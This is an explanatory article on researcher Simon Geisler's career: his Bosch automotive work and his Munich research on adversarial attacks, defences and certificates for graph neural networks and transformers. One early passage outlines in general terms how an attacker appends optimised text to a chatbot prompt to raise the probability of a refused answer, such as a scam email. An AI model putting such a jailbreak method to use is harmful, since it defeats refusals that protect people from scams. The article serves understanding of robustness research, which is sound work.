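# Simon Geisler: career and research on adversarial robustness

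## Who is Simon Geisler, and what path led him to Munich and Google?

Simon Geisler is a machine learning researcher who studies how small, deliberate changes to an input make a model fail. He worked on software for cars at Bosch, the German engineering company, from 2015 to 2020. He then did doctoral research under Stephan Günnemann at the Technical University of Munich (TUM), and by July 2025 he had moved to Google. Much of his research tests neural networks that process graphs, and since 2024 he has also published attacks on the large language models behind chatbots. His entry in ML Anthology, an index of machine learning papers, lists 24 publications. Nearly all his work is co-authored.

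### Attacks, graphs and language models

An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to a model's input, chosen to make the model fail. For example, a spammer might misspell a few words or add friendly sentences to an email until a spam filter lets it through. Zügner (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Neural Networks*, a doctoral thesis from Günnemann's group, uses much the same definition and adds that the change must be small. This condition matters because a spammer who rewrites the whole message as a birthday greeting hasn't fooled the filter, since the email is no longer spam.

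Adversarial robustness is how well a model keeps working correctly under such attacks. Random typos are a poor test of it, since a filter may handle thousands of them and still fail on the two or three that an attacker picks. Those are easier to find the more the attacker knows. An outsider can only send emails and see which ones arrive. Somebody with white-box access knows the filter's architecture (how its parts connect) and its parameters (the numbers it learned in training), and can calculate which change would lower the spam score most. Researchers often assume the attacker has this knowledge, because a filter that withstands the best possible attack by someone who knows everything about it will also withstand attackers who know less.

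The filter could also look at who writes to whom. Email addresses then become the nodes of a graph, and an edge joins any two addresses that have exchanged messages. A graph neural network (GNN) represents each node as a list of numbers, computed by combining information from the node's neighbours. In the simplest version, an address's score is the average of its contacts' scores. Suppose known spammers count as −1 and ordinary users as +1. A new address whose only contact is a spammer scores −1. If its owner tricks three ordinary users into replying, the score rises to +0.5 and the address looks respectable, even though the spam itself hasn't changed.

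Real GNNs weight the neighbours with learned numbers and repeat the step in several layers. *Long-Range Graph Wavelet Networks* (Guerranti, Forte and colleagues, 2025), which Geisler co-wrote, explains that in the standard design, a network with *l* layers carries information across at most *l* edges. So with two layers, a false edge can also change the scores of people whom the spammer never contacted, as long as they know someone who replied.

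Spam is a low-stakes example. In *Graph Neural Networks*, a survey chapter, Günnemann (2022) lists uses of GNNs that include fraud detection, cancer classification and predicting molecular properties, and argues that reliability becomes crucial as these models enter safety-critical settings and decisions about people.

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns from text and generates text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the prompt and whatever it has already written. Kamel, Guerranti and colleagues (2025), in *SAFT*, another of Geisler's joint papers, write the probability of a whole answer *y* to a prompt *x* as a product over its tokens:

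$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{m} \pi(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

Three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 make an answer with probability 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.36. If the spammer asks a chatbot to write his scam email and the developers have trained the model to refuse, the scam email has a very low probability as an answer. An attack adds text to the prompt, possibly gibberish, that raises this probability. White-box access gives the spammer the same advantage as it did with the filter, because he can calculate the probability of the answer he wants and keep the changes that raise it.

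### Heilbronn and Bosch

Geisler started as an engineer. Toptal's *Simon Geisler*, his profile on a marketplace for freelance engineers, lists a bachelor's degree in mechatronics and micro systems engineering from Heilbronn University in south-west Germany. The profile's claims about the scale and success of his projects are his own. The Technical University of Munich's page about him also lists a scholarship for gifted students from the Konrad Adenauer Foundation (2014–2016) and a Fulbright scholarship (2015), both from around this time.

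According to his account on Toptal, he started at Bosch as an intern, working on driver assistance systems that use digital maps. He ran user surveys and built phone apps, including one for hazard spots on the road. TUM lists him as a data scientist at the company from 2015 to 2020, in "Autonomous Driving and Connected Services" at Abstatt, near Heilbronn. While working at Bosch, he also took a master's degree in data science from 2016 to 2019, which Albstadt-Sigmaringen University ran in cooperation with the University of Mannheim.

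His main project there was a cloud-based warning system for wrong-way drivers on motorways, which used GPS positions and OpenStreetMap, a free map of the world. On Toptal, Geisler calls wrong-way driving a "needle-in-a-haystack phenomenon", and this rarity makes even a small error rate a problem. If one trip in a million went the wrong way and the detector misjudged one ordinary trip in ten thousand, it would raise about a hundred false alarms for each real one, and drivers would soon stop paying attention.

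The positions are also noisy: a GPS reading can be several metres off, and an exit ramp may run right beside the entrance. Geisler writes that he developed a detection algorithm based on a particle filter, a standard method for tracking something through unreliable measurements. It keeps many guesses at once, each placing the car on a particular stretch of road, heading in a particular direction. With each new reading, the algorithm moves every guess forward by the distance the car could have covered, gives more weight to guesses that fit the reading, and replaces those that fit badly with copies of the better ones. A single bad reading has little effect, and after several readings most of the weight is on one road and one direction. If that direction runs against the traffic, there is reason to send a warning.

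By the same account, he became the project's technical lead, with two other data scientists on his team, and designed the software that fed the algorithm, which had to handle readings that arrived out of order. The Toptal profile gives different figures for the project's reach. It mentions scalability to more than 100 million users in one place, regions of more than 100 million users in another, and products with more than 10 million users at the top. The larger number seems to describe the system's capacity or the regions' population, not how many people used the warning.

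The project also gave Geisler early practice with graphs. A road map is a graph, with junctions as nodes and stretches of road as edges, and he mentions processing "gigabytes of graph data" for the service. His last listed role at Bosch was senior system architect, where he redesigned a service that reports road conditions to automated vehicles.

From June to August 2019, Geisler was a deep learning intern at the Bosch Center for Artificial Intelligence in Sunnyvale, California. He worked on hazard detection, which means finding objects on the road that a car should not hit. He used stereo vision, which estimates an object's distance from how far it shifts between the images of two cameras in slightly different positions. Nearby objects shift more than distant ones. The network had to run in real time on the kind of computer that fits in a car. Geisler reports on Toptal that he beat the best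 existing results by more than 10% in relative terms and that publications were under review.

One of those was probably *Better, Faster Small Hazard Detection*, which appeared in 2022 in an IEEE journal on intelligent transportation systems. *Simon Geisler*, his entry in the CSAuthors database of computer science papers, includes it, and the subject matches the internship. The paper's subtitle promises "instance-aware" techniques and metrics, meaning ones that treat each object as a unit. For small hazards this makes a real difference. A lost exhaust pipe fills very few pixels of an image, so a detector can miss it completely and still label more than 99% of the pixels correctly. (The same database entry has a 2018 paper on predictive policing. No such work appears in his TUM or Toptal biographies, and it may well be by another Simon Geisler.)

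The two Bosch projects dealt with wrong-way drivers and lost exhaust pipes, which are accidental, whereas adversarial attacks are deliberate. In all these cases, average accuracy is a poor guide because the failures that matter are rare in ordinary data. This similarity may have drawn Geisler to robustness, but that is a guess, since he has not publicly explained his reasons.

### Günnemann's group in Munich

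Geisler left Bosch in 2020 and that year published his first paper with Günnemann, *Reliable Graph Neural Networks via Robust Aggregation*, at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. Their co-author was Daniel Zügner, whose thesis is the source of the definition of an attack given above.

Günnemann is professor of data analytics and machine learning at TUM. He mainly studies how to make machine learning reliable enough for safe use, especially on graphs and on data that change over time, according to the Munich Center for Machine Learning's page *Research Group Stephan Günnemann*. His group aims to develop methods that automatically handle corrupted sensors, measurement errors and deliberate manipulation, according to TUM's description of its robustness research. Geisler had spent years working with noisy GPS data, so the problems with sensors and measurement would have been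 familiar to him.

The group had made its name in graph learning with the other half, attacks. In 2018 Zügner, Amir Akbarnejad and Günnemann won the best research paper award at KDD, a leading data mining conference, for *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*. Until then most research on attacks had dealt with images. Graphs need different methods, partly because an attacker can darken a pixel slightly but can only add or remove a whole edge.

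A year later Zügner, Günnemann and Aleksandar Bojchevski, another doctoral student in the group, also published robustness certificates. A certificate is a mathematical proof that no change within a stated limit can alter a model's prediction. A failed attack can't prove this, since a better one might have worked. Suppose a certificate shows that the verdict on an email address withstands any change of up to two edges, and an attack flips the verdict by adding five. Nobody knows whether three or four changes would be enough to flip it, though a stronger attack or a tighter proof could settle the question.

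Geisler has worked on both attacks and defences, though more on attacks. *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021) applied both to much larger graphs than earlier studies had used, and he co-authored a 2022 paper on certificates. He says he is also interested in uncertainty estimation, which is about how a model can signal that its prediction is unreliable. He has repeatedly written papers with people from the group, including Bojchevski and Zügner on graphs and, later, Tom Wollschläger on language models.

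He was a research associate at TUM. On Toptal, he says he taught graduate courses in machine learning and was a main contributor to projects with Google and with Fraunhofer, a German applied research organisation. He was a research intern at Google DeepMind in London from June to October 2022, where he worked on neural networks for directed graphs.

### The doctorate and the move to Google

A reasonable estimate for the start of Geisler's doctorate is 2020, given when his Bosch job ended and his first paper with Günnemann appeared. The exact start date, thesis title and defence date are not public. TUM's page about him gives none of these details, and CSAuthors, a database with a separate category for doctoral theses, shows no thesis for him. He lists a PhD in computer science from TUM on his Toptal profile, which is evidence that he regards the degree as part of his education, and weaker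 evidence that he has completed it.

TUM still listed Geisler as a current member of the group in May 2025. By mid-December it had moved him to its alumni list, which includes people who have left whether or not they finished a degree. He had changed employers well before then. A footnote in the July 2025 paper by Kamel and colleagues reads "Now at Google", and one in the September paper by Guerranti and colleagues reads "Now at Google Research". Both papers also give his TUM address, as is usual when a researcher changes jobs before the work comes out.

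These footnotes are the best evidence for his current position, since they come from papers he co-wrote. His Google Scholar profile also listed Google Research as his affiliation in June 2026. His job title and team there are not public.

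## What did his doctoral research find about attacks on graph neural networks?

Geisler's graph papers mostly deal with node classification. In a typical test, the nodes are scientific papers, the edges are citations, and a GNN predicts each paper's subject from its words and its links to other papers. Adding a few false citations can make the prediction wrong. From 2020 on, Geisler and his co-authors designed defences against such attacks and scaled the attacks up to a graph of 111 million nodes. They also re-tested seven well-known defences, including one of their own, and found that most helped little or not at all.

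### One planted neighbour

GNNs usually combine a node's features with its neighbours' by taking a weighted sum or mean. Suppose three neighbours have the values 1, 2 and 3, with a mean of 2. If an attacker adds an edge to a node with the value 100, the mean rises to 26.5. If the added node has the value one million, the mean rises to about 250,000. The median rises from 2 to 2.5 in both cases.

In *Reliable Graph Neural Networks via Robust Aggregation* (2020), Geisler, Zügner and Günnemann built a defence on this difference. Daniel Zügner's prize-winning 2018 paper had introduced Nettack, one of the standard attacks on graphs. Statisticians compare estimates by their breakdown point, the smallest share of bad values that can push the result arbitrarily far. One bad value is enough to do this to the mean, however many good ones there are, while the median has the highest possible breakdown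 point, one half. In the example, two planted 100s only raise the median to 3, but three raise it to 51.5.

An ordinary median doesn't fit easily into a GNN because each node has a list of features and training relies on gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes in each input. Picking one central neighbour gives no gradient for the others. The 2020 paper's solution, the Soft Medoid, is a weighted average in which a neighbour's weight shrinks exponentially with its total distance from the others. This requires the distance between every pair of neighbours, or about 500,000 distances for a node with 1,000 neighbours.

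In 2021 Geisler and colleagues replaced it with the Soft Median, which needs only 1,000 distances for the same node, because it compares each neighbour with the median:

$$\mu(X) = \sum_v s_v\, x_v, \qquad s_v = \frac{\exp\left(-c_v / (T\sqrt{d})\right)}{\sum_u \exp\left(-c_u / (T\sqrt{d})\right)}, \qquad c_v = \lVert \bar{x} - x_v \rVert$$

Here $x_v$ is neighbour *v*'s list of *d* features, $\bar{x}$ is the median of each feature taken separately, and *T* is a setting called the temperature. In the example the median is 2.5, so the distances are 1.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 97.5. With *T* = 1 the weights are about 0.16, 0.42, 0.42 and practically zero, and the result is 2.27. A very high temperature gives the ordinary mean, and one near zero selects the neighbour closest to the median. The breakdown point is one half at any finite temperature.

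In the 2020 paper, Geisler and his co-authors used certificates to measure how much the Soft Medoid improves robustness. They calculated these with a method that Aleksandar Bojchevski had developed with Günnemann and another colleague. The method adds and deletes edges at random many times, takes a majority vote of the predictions, and calculates how many deliberate changes are guaranteed not to alter the result. The baseline was a graph convolutional network (GCN), a standard GNN that uses a weighted sum. On Cora ML, a small citation graph, correct GCN predictions were certified against 0.25 added edges on average. The most robust Soft Medoid network reached 0.89, but its accuracy was 77.0%, compared with 82.3% for the GCN. A milder setting reached 0.66 with no loss of accuracy. These are large relative gains, but even the best average guarantee covered less than one added edge.

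Nodes with few neighbours are hard to defend. A paper with one citation has two values to combine, its own and its neighbour's, so an attacker who adds two edges supplies half of the total. Geisler and colleagues therefore paired the Soft Medoid with graph diffusion, which adds weak links to nodes a few steps away and so brings more genuine values into the estimate. Diffusion alone barely helped. However, the combination made the network easier to fool by altering the nodes' features instead of the edges.

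### From thousands of nodes to 111 million

The Cora ML graph has fewer than 3,000 nodes, and in 2021 researchers still regarded PubMed, with 19,717, as large, although companies were already using GNNs at internet scale. Memory requirements made larger graphs hard to attack. An attacker can add an edge between any two nodes, and *n* nodes form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so doubling the nodes roughly quadruples the number of pairs. PubMed has about 194 million pairs, and a standard attack on it took around 20 GB of memory. For Papers 100M, a graph with 111 million nodes, Geisler and colleagues estimated that earlier methods would need roughly an exabyte, or a billion gigabytes.

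These methods need so much memory because they calculate a gradient for every possible edge, including those that don't exist. They treat each change as a probability between 0 and 1, raise the probabilities that do the most damage, and then scale them down so that their total fits the attacker's budget, which is the number of edges the attacker may change. The 2021 paper's attack does the same with a random sample of the possible edges. After each step, it replaces the edges whose probability has fallen to zero with newly drawn ones. Later it stops drawing new edges and refines the probabilities of those it has. At the end, it turns the probabilities into actual changes within the budget.

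Memory use now depends on the size of the sample, not on the number of node pairs. On a large graph the attack never tests most of the possible edges, but it can still work because it needs only enough harmful edges, not the best set. On small graphs it did about as much damage as the full version. On larger ones the sample size mattered more, and running the attack for longer partly made up for a small sample. Training a network on a graph of about 170,000 nodes and then attacking it took less than two minutes.

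Geisler and his co-authors also found that most attacks maximised an unsuitable loss. An attacker wants to lower accuracy, but accuracy only changes when a prediction flips, so it gives no gradient to follow. Most attacks instead maximised cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right class. For example, in a task with two classes, the network might give the right class a probability of 0.1 for one node and 0.55 for another. Lowering the first probability to 0.01 adds 2.3 to the loss but doesn't change accuracy, because the network already gets that node wrong. Lowering the second to 0.45 flips the prediction but adds only 0.2. An attack on cross-entropy will therefore waste much of its budget on nodes that are already wrong, and in their experiments the loss often rose while accuracy stayed the same.

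The popular Carlini–Wagner loss ignores nodes that are already wrong, but it doesn't favour the nearly wrong ones, so it can spend everything on confident predictions without flipping any. One of the paper's replacements counts cross-entropy only over correctly classified nodes. With a simple greedy attack on PubMed, this doubled the drop in accuracy. It did little for the stronger step-by-step attack, because nodes that had just flipped lost their weight and drifted back. For that attack the authors used

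$$\tanh\left(\max_{c \neq c^*} z_c - z_{c^*}\right)$$

where $z_{c^*}$ is the network's score for the right class and the other term is the highest score among the wrong ones. The curve is steepest where the two scores are equal and flattens out on both sides, so the attack concentrates on undecided nodes and pushes them safely past the boundary.

With a budget of 10% of the edges on Cora ML, the sampled attack cut the GCN's accuracy from 82.7% to 64.5%, and the full version cut it to 66.2%. On Products, a graph with 2.4 million nodes, changing roughly 2% of the edges brought accuracy below 60%, about what a network achieves when it ignores the graph. On Papers 100M, Geisler and his coauthors attacked one node at a time. When they could change a quarter as many edges as the node had, they succeeded about 90% of the time, and the Soft Median cut this to about 30%. To work at that scale, they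 used PPRGo, a memory-saving GNN from an earlier paper led by Bojchevski.

The Soft Median also held up well on Cora ML, where its best version kept 77.0% accuracy under the sampled attack. But that attack was calculated on an ordinary GCN and then applied to the Soft Median network. Geisler and his co-authors also ran direct attacks, and warned that their defence could give a false sense of security.

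### Seven defences, attacked again

Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues then examined this weakness in testing in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, presented at NeurIPS in 2022. They surveyed 49 published defences and found that almost all had been tested only against attacks that took no account of the defence. Bojchevski, by then at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security, was again a co-author.

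The defence Jaccard-GCN, for example, deletes edges between nodes whose features have little in common, such as a citation linking a biology paper to one on databases. Attacks designed for an undefended network tend to add such edges, so the defence removes them and looks strong. An adaptive attack, which is designed for a particular defence, adds only edges that Jaccard-GCN won't delete. The authors worked out a first version in about half an hour.

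Before running any experiments, they picked seven defences of different kinds, mostly by citation count. They tuned each one's settings to make it as robust as they could. The table gives results on Cora ML for attacks that change the graph after training. A score of 0 means the network does no better than one that ignores the graph, and 1 means perfect accuracy.

| Defence | How it works | Attack made for the undefended GCN | Adaptive attack |
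|---|---|---|---|
| None (GCN) | – | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Jaccard-GCN | Deletes edges between dissimilar nodes | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| SVD-GCN | Keeps only the broad patterns of the graph | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| ProGNN | Learns a cleaner graph during training | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| GRAND | Trains on copies with some features blanked out | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| GNNGuard | Filters out dissimilar neighbours in every layer | 0.39 | 0.15 |
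| RGCN | Gives less weight to uncertain features | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Soft Median | Gives less weight to outlying neighbours | 0.40 | 0.29 |

All seven defences look better than no defence against the borrowed attack, but against adaptive attacks, three are worse than no defence and ProGNN only matches it. Mujkanovic and colleagues found that adaptive attacks lowered robustness scores by 40% on average across all their settings on Cora ML.

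SVD-GCN did worst. It rebuilds the graph from its strongest overall patterns, which removes most isolated false edges and makes gradients so unstable that ordinary attacks get little use out of them. For the attack only, Geisler and his coauthors replaced this step with a simple approximation that weights each possible edge by how much of it survives the rebuilding. The resulting attack, which took about three days to develop, mostly added links to nodes that already had many. Accuracy fell to 9% with 5% of the edges changed.

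Geisler's own defence, the Soft Median, scored best in the table, but its lead over the undefended GCN was much smaller than under the borrowed attack. The lead vanished when the attacker changed the graph before training, so that the network also learned from the false edges. In that setting, the Soft Median and the undefended GCN both scored 0.12 under attacks made for each of them.

Geisler and his co-authors published their altered graphs as a quick check for new defences. Failing the check proves that a defence is weak, but passing proves little, because SVD-GCN would have partly passed if the collection had left out the graphs altered specifically to attack it. They argued that anyone who proposes a defence should first make a reasonable effort to break it. That seems right, given that half an hour was enough to break one defence. The main experiments used only two citation graphs,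 each with fewer than 2,500 nodes, so the ranking of the defences may not carry over to other data. GRAND, for instance, did better on Citeseer than on Cora ML.

### Does the right answer change too?

One objection to all of these tests is that altering a graph may change the correct answer, just as spam rewritten as a birthday greeting is no longer spam. People can see that a slightly altered photo of a cat still shows a cat, but nobody can check a graph this way. If an attacker adds four citations from another field to a paper that has two, the paper may now look like one from that field, and the network may be right to reclassify it. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023), the longer version of the re-test, acknowledges that this problem is harder for graphs than for images, but limits only the number of changed edges, as most earlier work had done.

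Gosch, Sturm and colleagues, including Geisler, addressed the objection in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (2023). They generated artificial graphs with two classes of node and known edge probabilities, so they could calculate a node's most likely class before and after an attack. Two nodes of the same class had a 0.63% chance of an edge, and two of different classes had a 0.15% chance. A neighbour from class A therefore raises the odds that a node belongs to class A about fourfold. If a node has two A neighbours and its features don't favour either class, adding two B neighbours makes the classes equally likely, and adding a third makes B more likely.

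The objection was largely correct for big changes. In one setting, where the features alone gave 68% accuracy and the edges raised it to 92%, one added edge changed the right answer for 9% of nodes, and three changed it for 47%. Adding two more edges than the node already had changed it for over 99%. When attacking single nodes, the re-test of the seven defences allowed up to twice as many changes as the node had edges, so its largest attacks probably went past this point in many cases.

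Networks can also fail in the opposite way, by keeping a prediction that the new edges have made wrong. The authors call this over-robustness. In a setting with weaker features, it accounted for 30.3% of a GCN's measured robustness under a weak attack and 11.4% under Nettack. Spreading the known labels along the edges and combining them with the network's predictions cut the 30.3% to 20.9% without lowering accuracy.

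Gosch and colleagues found that under strong attacks, models ranked the same whether or not the measurement accounted for changes in the correct answer, but under weak attacks the ranking could change a great deal. This is a second reason to use adaptive attacks, and it suggests that the comparisons in the 2022 re-test are more trustworthy than its exact scores. The evidence comes mainly from artificial graphs, because nobody knows the true probabilities in a real graph.

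The objection does not apply to some problems. Geisler, Sommer and colleagues (2021), in *Generalization of Neural Combinatorial Solvers Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, attacked networks that try to solve logic puzzles and plan routes. In the logic puzzles, called SAT problems, the network must decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause of a formula. For example, "(*a* or *b*) and (*a* or *c*)" is satisfied when *a* is true. An attacker can remove *b* and *c* or replace them with other terms, and the formula still has a solution as long as *a* remains in both clauses. The travelling salesperson problem is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. The researchers added a city between two neighbouring stops on that trip, placing it where a detour from any other pair of cities would be longer. This guarantees that the new shortest route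 is the old one plus the detour.

Small changes of this kind easily made the tested networks give wrong answers. This matters because hard puzzles take a lot of computation to solve, so researchers tend to train and test networks on puzzles that are easy to generate with known answers. A network can then score well by relying on quirks of the generator. These attacks find puzzles that are hard for the particular network, and the right answers are known without having to solve them.

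### Training on attacks

The re-test had left out one important kind of defence, adversarial training, in which the network trains on graphs that an attacker has just altered. According to the longer version, this method "requires an entire paper on its own". Gosch, Geisler and colleagues, including Zügner, published such a paper in 2023, *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*.

Geisler and his co-authors began with a flaw in earlier tests. Researchers had trained networks on the whole graph, including the test nodes, and hidden only those nodes' labels. A network could therefore memorise the clean graph and ignore the attacker's changes. It would be perfectly robust but useless on new data. Geisler and his co-authors built a network that did almost exactly this. They also showed that most of the gains in an influential earlier paper came from this leaked information rather than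 from adversarial training. In their own tests, they kept the test nodes out of training.

Two further changes made the method work. Geisler and his co-authors used networks that learn how much weight to give to nodes one, two or more steps away, whereas a GCN uses a fixed rule. They also limited the changes to each node, usually to half the number of its edges. Earlier attacks limited only the total number of changes. On Cora ML, a 5% limit allows 798 changes, while most nodes have fewer than three edges, so an attacker could replace a node's entire surroundings. A network trained against attacks with only a total limit learned to ignore the graph almost completely, which protects it from the attacks but defeats the purpose of using a GNN.

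On Citeseer, the best-known version of the new method had 73.7% accuracy on the clean graph and 70.1% after an adaptive attack with a budget of 25% of the edges. In the same test, an ordinary GCN fell from 72.0% to 45.3%, and the Soft Median kept 61.5%. The result depends partly on the limit for each node, without which the adversarially trained network fell to 60.9%. The method also brought gains on other kinds of graph, but on Squirrel, where linked nodes often belong to different classes, its clean accuracy was 37.8%, compared with 42.0% for the GCN.

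*Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* (2024), also co-written by Geisler, extends the approach to a newer type of network. A graph transformer can pass information between nodes that share no edge. It gets information about the graph's shape partly from positional encodings, numbers that describe a node's position, such as its distance from other nodes. Adding a single edge can change many of these numbers abruptly, so the authors designed smooth approximations to make gradient-based attacks possible. They attacked five graph transformers and found them "catastrophically fragile" in some settings and more robust in others. After normal training, neither graph transformers nor ordinary GNNs were clearly more robust. With adversarial training, the transformers could be significantly more robust than GNNs with fixed rules for combining neighbours, which the authors attribute to the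 transformers' flexibility.

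## What did he do at Google DeepMind, and what followed in his graph research?

Geisler had designed his own positional encodings before that 2024 study of graph transformers. They came out of his 2022 internship at Google DeepMind and appeared at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, in *Transformers Meet Directed Graphs* (2023), which he wrote with Günnemann and DeepMind's Yujia Li, Daniel Mankowitz, Taylan Cemgil and Cosmin Paduraru. The paper deals with the direction of edges, and his later graph papers also address the problem of distance.

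### Telling a transformer where each node sits

Without positional encodings, a transformer treats its input as an unordered set. For text, the usual encoding uses sine and cosine waves to give each word a list of numbers that depends on its place in the sentence.

Graphs have no first or second node, so researchers often use the graph Laplacian instead. This is the matrix *D* − *A*, where *A* has a 1 for every edge and *D* has each node's number of neighbours on its diagonal. An eigenvector of this matrix has one number per node, and multiplying it by the matrix only rescales it, by a factor called the eigenvalue. Eigenvectors with small eigenvalues give neighbouring nodes similar numbers. On a chain of nodes, the eigenvectors are cosine waves, much like the encodings for text.

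This works well only if the matrix is symmetric, so researchers usually treat every edge as two-way and lose its direction. In a graph of a computer program, for example, an edge may mean that one line needs a value from another, and the encoding no longer shows which line comes first.

### The magnetic Laplacian

Geisler and his co-authors kept the direction by using complex numbers. The magnetic Laplacian was decades old, and a GNN named MagNet already used it, but they turned its eigenvectors into positional encodings for transformers. The formula is

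$$L^{(q)} = D_s - A_s \odot \exp\left(i\,\Theta^{(q)}\right), \qquad \Theta^{(q)}_{u,v} = 2\pi q\,(A_{u,v} - A_{v,u})$$

Here $A_{u,v}$ is 1 if an edge runs from *u* to *v*, and 0 otherwise. $A_s$ is the same matrix with every edge made two-way, $D_s$ holds the number of neighbours each node has in $A_s$, and ⊙ multiplies matrices entry by entry. The potential *q* controls how strongly edge direction affects the result. At *q* = 0 the result is the ordinary Laplacian.

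One can picture a complex number as an arrow with a length and an angle, and exp(*iθ*) as an arrow of length 1 at angle *θ*. Take two nodes and *q* = 1/4. If edges run both ways, $A_{1,2} - A_{2,1}$ is 0, so the angle is 0 and the exponential is 1. If the only edge runs from node 1 to node 2, the angle is a quarter turn in one entry and minus a quarter turn in the other, which gives *i* and −*i*:

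$$L_{\text{two-way}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad L_{\text{one-way}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -i \\ i & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first eigenvector, with eigenvalue 0, is (1, 1) for the two-way graph and (1, −*i*) for the one-way graph. So the two arrows point the same way when the edge is two-way, and node 2's arrow is a quarter turn behind node 1's when the edge is one-way. Reversing the one-way edge gives (1, *i*), which puts node 2's arrow a quarter turn ahead.

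In a longer one-way chain, each edge adds to the angle, so the angle shows how far along the chain a node is. With *q* = 1/4, however, four edges make a full turn, so the fifth node would have the same angle as the first. Geisler and colleagues therefore set *q* to 0.1 or 0.25 divided by an upper limit on the number of one-way edges in a path, which keeps the whole graph within a quarter turn. If two routes of different lengths lead to the same node, their edges imply different angles, and the eigenvector gives a compromise between them.

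Geisler and his co-authors proposed a second encoding, based on the chance that a random walk, forwards or backwards along the edges, gets from one node to another in a few steps.

### Distances, sorting networks and source code

They first tested whether a transformer could work out the distances between nodes from the encodings. On random directed graphs, the typical error for directed distances was 1.06 steps with the magnetic Laplacian, 1.36 with random walks and 2.08 with the ordinary Laplacian. For distances that ignore direction, the magnetic and ordinary Laplacians both had an error of 0.31.

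The next task was to judge whether a sorting network is correct. A sorting network is a fixed list of comparators, each of which sorts the values in two positions. With positions 0, 1 and 2, the comparators (0,2), (0,1), (1,2) sort any three values. In reverse order, they incorrectly turn 3, 1, 2 into 1, 3, 2. If each comparator is a node, with an edge to the next comparator that uses one of its values, both versions give the same triangle when edge directions are removed. A model given only the undirected graph can't distinguish them.

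Reading the comparators as a sequence has the opposite problem, because independent comparators can be reordered without changing the result. One standard network for eight values has over a million equivalent orderings, all of which give the same directed graph.

Geisler and his co-authors trained on 800,000 networks for 7 to 11 values and tested on networks for 13 to 16. Magnetic and random-walk encodings did about equally well and far better than the rest. The sequence encodings used for text worked near the training sizes but not on longer networks. The ordinary Laplacian barely beat guessing, unsurprisingly, since the test set included reversed networks. A GNN that took direction into account matched the magnetic transformer at 13 values and fell slightly behind on longer networks, so much of the benefit came from using direction rather than from the transformer.

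The third task was to predict a Python function's name from its code, using a public collection of about 450,000 functions. The collection's standard graphs keep the order in which the programmer wrote the statements. Geisler and his coauthors took a function that computes an F1 score, a common measure of accuracy, and reordered a few lines without changing what it does. The best existing model's prediction switched between "accuracy", "precision" and "unknown". This resembles the attacks in Geisler's other work, where a change to the input that shouldn't matter changes the output. The researchers counted 4,096 ways to write the function. Their own graph is the same for all of them because it records only which computations depend on which.

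| Model | Graph | Positional encoding | F1 score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier model | Statement order | Depth in the syntax tree | 19.37 |
| Improved version | Statement order | Depth in the syntax tree | 21.03 |
| Improved version | Data flow | Depth in the syntax tree | 21.61 |
| Improved version | Data flow | Random walk | 21.82 |
| Improved version | Data flow | Magnetic Laplacian | 22.22 |

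The paper's main result is a relative gain of 14.7% over the best earlier model. More than half of the gain comes from what the authors call "small tricks", such as changes to training, and only about a fifth comes from the magnetic encoding. All the models in the table also contain a GNN, and without one the magnetic encoding reached just 19.43%.

The paper also describes several limits. Performance drops sharply if the potential is too high, and earlier work offers little guidance on choosing it. Multiplying an eigenvector by any nonzero complex number gives another valid one, so Geisler and his coauthors rotate each eigenvector to give a chosen starting node the angle 0. This suits graphs with a natural starting point, such as the first line of a function. If several eigenvectors share an eigenvalue, the encoding can depend on how the nodes are numbered. The attention step compares all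 pairs of nodes, which takes a lot of computation on large graphs. The graphs for code leave out the order of print statements, and they would be poorly suited to predicting how long a program takes to run.

### Reaching distant nodes

Standard GNNs also struggle to pass information between distant nodes. They need more layers to reach further, but the benefit is limited because each node must compress information from a fast-growing neighbourhood into a fixed-length list of numbers, a problem called over-squashing. When few paths connect two nodes, the influence of one on the other typically shrinks exponentially with distance.

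Geisler, Kosmala and colleagues (2024), in *Spatio-Spectral Graph Neural Networks*, which they presented at NeurIPS, kept the usual exchange between neighbours and added a global one. In its simplest form, a layer computes

$$H_{\text{new}} = \text{Spatial}(H; A) + V\left(\hat{g}(\lambda) \odot \left[V^{\top} f(H)\right]\right)$$

*H* holds the nodes' current features, Spatial is an ordinary GNN layer, and *f* is a learned transformation of each node's features. The columns of *V* are the Laplacian eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues *λ*. Multiplying by $V^{\top}$ forms weighted sums over all nodes, the learned function $\hat{g}$ strengthens or weakens each sum, and multiplying by *V* maps the results back to every node.

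When a single edge joins two tightly knit groups of nodes, the first eigenvector has roughly the same value at every node, so its sum is close to an average over the graph. The second is positive in one group and negative in the other, so its sum measures how the groups differ. Every node receives both sums in one step, however far apart the groups are.

Geisler and his coauthors proved that such a network can keep the influence between two nodes above a limit that doesn't depend on their distance. They also showed why message passing alone is inefficient for some global operations, such as sending one average to all nodes. With *p* steps of message passing, there are always graphs on which the error shrinks more slowly than $1/p^{\alpha}$, for every positive *α*.

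In an experiment on predicting distances from a starting node, many of which exceeded 30 steps, ordinary message passing predicted about 20 for every node beyond its reach, roughly the average in the training data. On a benchmark that asks for the functions of peptides (short chains of amino acids), the new network had an average precision of 0.731, compared with 0.716 for the best earlier model, and used about 40% fewer parameters. On a companion benchmark about the peptides' structure, it was practically level with the best. The authors call their networks "data-hungry". Computing the eigenvectors also took up to half an hour for most datasets, though it only had to be done once.

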